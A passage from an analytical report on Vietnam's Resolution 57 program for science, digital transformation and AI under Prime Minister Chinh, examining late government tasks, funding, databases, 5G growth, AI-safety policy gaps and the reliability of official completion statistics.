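| Full scholarships to leading foreign universities in AI, semiconductors and other strategic technologies | Education and Training | Party notice, 4 July 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
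| Policies and funding to develop staff for innovation and for fields such as AI and semiconductors | Finance | Amended action program | 30 September 2025 |

Only the last of these came from the action program. The science ministry had been given a month to write the computing plan, in consultation with other ministries on finance, staff and foreign experts, and on 7 November the plan was a week late. The short delay is understandable, but the ministry already had a draft strategy to work from, which had proposed three computing centres months earlier.

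It is unclear whether the ministries finished these three tasks. Later policy dealt with the same needs in other ways. In March 2026 Chinh asked the Government Steering Committee to make it easier for foreign investors to build large data centres, the People's Army Newspaper reported, and the Vietnamese company CMC has put more than $250 million into one in Ho Chi Minh City. Private data centres add computing power, but their owners set the price. The draft strategy had called for state centres partly so that researchers, small companies and public agencies could buy computing time at a reasonable price.

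The August 2026 strategy includes exchange programs for AI postgraduates, engineers and scientists, which are different from full scholarships. Its target of 10,000 highly qualified professionals still depends on policies like the ones that were late.

### AI risk

Party and Government documents discuss security at length, but three concerns are easily confused with the safety of AI itself. Cybersecurity protects computer systems from attackers. Data protection limits what others may do with people's information. National control of data, which the documents call sovereignty, keeps Vietnamese data under Vietnamese authority. An AI system can satisfy all three and still be unsafe. For example, a flood-warning model might run on a secure server in Hanoi and use properly protected data, yet fail to predict a flood because its developers trained it on too few examples.

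In Resolution 57 the Politburo concentrated on the first three. It called cybersecurity and data security a requirement in all the work, wanted Vietnam to be among the world's leading countries in both, and called for large databases under Vietnamese sovereignty. It addressed the wider harms of AI only indirectly, by calling for efforts to reduce the negative effects of digital technology on society.

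According to the Party's list, the amended action program assigned the Ministry of Public Security to write plans for stopping cyberattacks, online espionage and hostile propaganda, and for training cybersecurity staff. Three ministries were to develop national security platforms. In September 2025 the Party also demanded that at least 15% of the cost of every information technology project go to cybersecurity and data security. The published summaries of the program include no comparable task for testing whether AI systems are reliable or for controlling what they do.

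The draft strategy went further, calling for AI to be safe, transparent and responsible, with respect for human rights. It proposed a mechanism for oversight and risk management, and included plans for ethical guidelines, rules on which authorities supervise AI systems, and tools for checking content from AI products. These were short instructions to prepare rules and did not describe the dangers the rules should prevent. In the 2026 strategy, safe and trustworthy AI governance became one of nine pillars.

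As head of the Government Steering Committee, Chinh spoke of AI mainly as a source of growth. On 15 November 2025 he told its members that economic restructuring needed science and innovation, "with data and artificial intelligence serving as core drivers", in the English wording of the People's Army Newspaper. In March 2026 he called for completing incentives to attract large technology companies and develop key products, particularly in semiconductors and AI. He also asked for data standards and faster work on the national databases. The short news agency reports of these two meetings contain no statement from him about the safety of AI systems, though he may have said more than they include.

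As prime minister, Chinh raised AI elsewhere, at a discussion on AI cooperation during the ASEAN summit meetings of May 2025. He asked for closer coordination so that AI development would be "safe, ethical, and inclusive", according to VietnamPlus' *ASEAN Summit*. He also wanted AI governance to follow global standards. He was addressing Vietnam's partners in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and China, and his remarks set no task or deadline for any Vietnamese ministry.

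## What was completed and what was late

By early March 2026, 102 of 103 central and local agencies had issued plans for the year under Resolution 57, and 911 of its 1,633 tasks were complete, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Acceleration of science, technology, innovation, and digital transformation* (2026). The digital economy made up about 14% of GDP in 2025, less than half the 2030 target, according to Báo ảnh Việt Nam's *Resolution 57 Paves Way for Viet Nam's Digital-Era Breakthrough* (2026).

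Official reports use all of these figures as evidence of progress, but they measure different things. An agency can issue a plan in a few weeks without changing anything else. A completed task usually means that a law, a fund or a database exists, or at least that someone has reported it does. Only the share of GDP measures a change in the economy.

### The starting point in March 2025

When the science ministry (Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ) reviewed progress on 26 March 2025, eleven weeks into the action program, most ministries and provinces already had plans. Six central agencies still had none, including the Government Office, which later published the list of other bodies' late tasks.

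Eleven weeks into the January program, none of its 12 tasks on highly skilled staff had produced a concrete result. That is not surprising so early, but a year later the work still consisted mostly of plans and drafts. By March 2026 the Ministry of Education and Training had submitted three draft decrees and four schemes on staff for science and digital transformation.

Online services had got worse, with fully online applications falling from 45.7% in December 2024 to 40.08% in February 2025. The science ministry linked the fall partly to the merging of agencies, which affected services such as renewing driving licences and issuing criminal record certificates. The mergers can only be part of the explanation, because the main ministry mergers took effect in March, though preparations for them may have caused disruption earlier. The ministry also admitted that work on redesigning procedures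 for online use had made no progress.

It also expected only about half of adults to have a digital signature certificate by the end of 2025, short of the 70% goal for that year.

### The late tasks of November 2025

The Government Office (Văn phòng Chính phủ) table of late tasks has 74 entries as of 7 November 2025. Of these, 35 cite Resolution 71/NQ-CP, the Government's amended action program. They cover 34 separate tasks, because the task of issuing rules for public-private partnerships appears twice. The other 39 entries, more than half of the total, came from the Party's side, with 36 from notices by the Central Steering Committee and the offices serving it, and three from its Plan 02 on connected digital transformation across the Party and the state.

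The Ministry of Finance led 18 of the 35 entries from the action program, one of them jointly. Another 11 were assigned to whole groups, such as all ministries or all provinces. The home affairs ministry and the agriculture and environment ministry had two each, and the public security and education ministries had one each. The science ministry, which had to follow up with the others, led none.

The Ministry of Finance appears so often because many measures to help research require changes to the rules on tax, budgets or state property. Its late tasks included better loans for science and engineering students, and rules for judging state-owned companies' investments as a whole rather than individually, presumably so that one failed research project would not count against the managers. Three of its late tasks were databases, on insurance, business registration and public finance. Six of the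 18 entries were due by 31 May, so they were more than five months late.

Some of the Party's deadlines were so short that missing them is weak evidence of neglect. A notice of 15 October gave the Ministry of Public Security until 20 October to submit a decision on the national data architecture, the rules for governing data and a national data dictionary. In June, ministries and provinces had 12 days to upgrade the systems that handle administrative procedures.

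The Party's wider list for the same date, *Tổng hợp các nhiệm vụ có thời hạn hoàn thành đến 31/12/2025*, has 589 tasks, of which 131 were overdue. It includes work led by Party committees, which explains some of the difference from the Government Office's 74. These are the figures for some of its main fields:

| Field | Unfinished tasks due by 31 December 2025 | Already overdue on 7 November |
|---|---|---|
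| Law and policy on digital transformation | 73 | 39 |
| Digital infrastructure | 14 | 8 |
| Databases and shared platforms | 163 | 20 |
| Law and policy on science and innovation | 81 | 12 |
| Strategic technologies | 27 | 6 |
| Investment and finance for science | 26 | 2 |

The list has no category for finished tasks, so 131 out of 589 is not a failure rate for the whole effort. The first row still shows a poor result, because more than half of the remaining legal tasks on digital transformation were late with eight weeks left in 2025. The Politburo had made law the first priority and wanted the work largely finished that year.

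But the Government Office's table probably overstates the delays. Two entries list the rules for public-private partnerships as unfinished, but another requires agencies to set up such partnerships for databases under Decree 180/2025/NĐ-CP, which the Government had issued on 1 July. The table also lists the Ministry of Finance as late in drafting amendments to seven laws, including those on bidding, customs and public investment, although the National Assembly had amended all seven in June 2025 in Law 90/2025/QH15. Perhaps part of each task remained, or nobody had updated the entries.

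Officials also mistakenly reported unfinished work as complete. In December 2025, Quảng Ngãi's provincial science department (Sở Khoa học và Công nghệ) published *Kết quả thực hiện các nhiệm vụ theo TBKL* (2025), which marks as "completed" a task to build 114 national and specialised databases and connect them to the National Data Center. The department could only have finished its own share, and two months later 45 databases were still not connected.

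### The fund for strategic industries

The Strategic Industrial Development Investment Fund was assigned in several documents but not completed. The Politburo called for the fund in Resolution 57, and in January 2025 the Government told agencies to prepare its legal basis. In March the science ministry listed it among the finance ministry's urgent tasks. The amended program then gave the ministries of finance and of industry and trade until 30 September to submit a proposal to the prime minister. On 7 November the proposal was more than five weeks overdue.

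What happened to it after that is unclear. The task was only to propose the fund, so even if the proposal had been on time, Chinh would still have had to approve it, and the state would have had to find the money, hire managers and choose investments.

Two other funds are easy to mistake for this one. The first is the national venture capital fund, which is meant to buy stakes in start-ups or invest in other venture funds. The Government issued rules for it in Decree 264/2025/NĐ-CP (Chính phủ, 2025), but in June 2026, after Chinh had left, the science ministry was still proposing to set it up, with an initial $100 million (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, *Bộ KH&CN đề xuất thành lập Quỹ đầu tư mạo hiểm*, 2026).

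The other is the national AI fund. According to Lao Dong, the science ministry and a deputy prime minister agreed not to pursue it because they preferred to use existing funds. The same reasoning could apply to the strategic industries fund, since the proposed venture fund would also support strategic technologies. That would be a sensible reason to drop it, but a task the Government deliberately abandoned would look the same in a list of late work as one a ministry neglected.

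The prime minister also approved a national research and innovation scheme for strategic technologies on 28 December 2025, according to Báo ảnh Việt Nam's *Resolution 57*. Báo Đầu tư's *Phê duyệt Chương trình KHCN và đổi mới sáng tạo quốc gia* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Ho Quoc Dung approved a special national program in the same field in August 2026.

### What the Government achieved under Chinh

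Lawmaking was the clearest success. By late September 2025, the National Assembly had passed 19 laws and seven resolutions submitted by Chinh's Government on science, innovation and digital transformation, according to the State Bank of Vietnam. The Government had eight more bills ready for the next session. Anyone can check whether a law exists, so this part of the record does not depend on officials' own reports.

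Many of these laws needed decrees before agencies could apply them. Between 20 December 2025 and 26 February 2026, agencies submitted 15 decrees and one resolution to the Government and the prime minister. VietNamNet counts 195 legal documents that the science ministry had issued or drafted for approval by November 2026, but some date from after Chinh's departure.

The state also budgeted more money. The annual budget for science and technology was around VND12 trillion before Resolution 57, according to VietNamNet. It rose to VND75 trillion (nearly $3 billion) in 2025 and VND95 trillion in 2026. The later figures also cover innovation and digital transformation, and Vietnam already had a national digital transformation program, so the increase was not really sixfold. Still, the Government came close to the Politburo's 3% target in the first year, as the National Assembly had budgeted roughly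 VND2,550 trillion for all state spending in 2025.

Agencies found it harder to use the money. The Government Office's November table lists ministries and provinces as late in submitting their funding needs, which were due in September and October. The finance and science ministries were also late with detailed guidance on how to apply.

Work on databases went more slowly, though some had begun to save people paperwork. By March 2026, the agencies in charge of nine basic databases had announced which of their data could replace documents in applications on the national public service portal. A person whose details are already in one of these databases should no longer have to submit a copy of the corresponding document.

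The 5G network grew quickly, but the best figures date from after Chinh left office. By the end of September 2026, five months after his successor took over the committee, Vietnam had 60,034 base stations covering 93.4% of the population, VietNamNet reports. Subscriptions nearly doubled in the eleven months to August, reaching 27.2 million. Companies built much of the network while Chinh was in office, with financial support that the National Assembly had approved in February 2025.

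Not all of the improvement in mobile internet came from Resolution 57, however. According to the science ministry's March report, average download speed rose 66% between December 2024 and February 2025, to 144.5 megabits per second. The Politburo issued the resolution on 22 December, and companies could hardly have built much with the new support by February. By September 2026 the speed was around 230 megabits per second, according to Ookla figures published by VietNamNet. If the two sources measured speed in the same way, about 40% of the increase since December 2024 came in the first two months.

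### The count of March 2026

The science ministry's count of 5 March 2026 is the fullest one from Chinh's time in office:

| Status | Tasks | Share given by the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 911 | 72% |
| Under way and on schedule | 214 | 17% |
| Overdue | 146 | 11% |
| Regular tasks | 362 | 22% |
| Total | 1,633 | |

The percentages add up to 122 because the ministry used two different totals. It calculated the first three shares out of 1,271 tasks, reasonably excluding regular tasks because they have no end date. It then gave the regular tasks as a share of all 1,633. A reader who sees "1,633 tasks" followed by "72% completed" will naturally take this as a share of the whole, but the completed tasks make up only 56% of the 1,633.

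The 72% figure also makes the remaining work look better than it was. On 5 March, 146 of the 360 unfinished tasks with deadlines, or about 41%, were already late. Later that month Chinh's committee discussed 77 overdue tasks, but that number included only tasks the committee itself had assigned. The ministry's count covers all tasks under Resolution 57, including those from the Party.

A high completion rate also does not mean that the agencies had planned well. Although almost all had issued their plans for 2026, only nine of 34 provinces and cities had set clear indicators for judging results, and only three had clearly defined what the head of each unit was responsible for. The Politburo had asked for this kind of personal responsibility in December 2024.

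### How far the targets had moved

Most of the targets run to 2030, so it would be unfair to call them missed. The digital economy target is the easiest to follow. The digital economy's share of GDP would have to grow by about 16% a year to rise from 14.02% in 2025 to 30% in 2030. If the whole economy grew by 8% a year, the digital economy would have to grow by roughly 26% a year.

The available evidence points to slower growth. In a report cited by Báo ảnh Việt Nam, Google, the investment company Temasek and the consultancy Bain estimated that Vietnam's digital economy grew by about 17% in 2025, to $39 billion. They measured the value of transactions, while the National Statistics Office measures value added, so the comparison is rough. If value added also grew by 17% a year and GDP by 8%, the digital economy would reach only about 21% of GDP in 2030.

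Progress on inventions is harder to judge. The science ministry reports that applications for intellectual property protection rose by 33% in 2025, well above the Politburo's target of 16–18% a year for patents. But intellectual property also includes things like trademarks, and a rise in trademark applications would be little evidence of more research. Vietnamese people and organisations filed 254 patent applications in the two months to mid-February 2026, a rate of about 1,500 a year.

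### How strong the evidence is

Almost all these figures come from the state or media it controls. The most favourable reading is that Chinh's Government changed the law unusually fast, found the money and kept pressing ministries about their delays, even while it was merging many of them. The laws and the growth of 5G support this well. The delays also look less serious given the short deadlines and out-of-date entries.

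There is less evidence of what ordinary people gained. Việt Nam News' *More effort needed to actualise Resolution 57* (2026) quotes a hospital patient in Hanoi who now needs only her identity card for check-ups, and a bank employee who books a slot online for land mortgage procedures instead of queuing from five in the morning. These are real improvements, but the newspaper chose the examples, and it traces the country's digital transformation to a program begun in 2020.

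A critic could argue that the system rewards officials for reporting success. In July 2025 the Party told ministers and provincial leaders to treat turning indicators green on its monitoring system as an important measure of a leader's ability. Some tasks are also so vague that officials cannot fail them. An official could mark one task in the action program complete without appointing anyone, because the task was only to "strive" for a suitable proportion of leaders with scientific or technical expertise by the end of 2025.

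This criticism is hard to dismiss because it is based on the state's own documents, and it makes the completion rates the least reliable part of the record. However, it does not show that officials falsified results on a large scale. The public lists of late tasks suggest that many agencies reported their failures, or at least that their superiors noticed them.

International rankings can't yet show the program's effect. The World Intellectual Property Organization ranked Vietnam 43rd of 139 economies in its 2026 Global Innovation Index, one place higher than in 2025. Much of the data in such an index is a year or more old, so the 2026 ranking could barely reflect laws the National Assembly passed in 2025.
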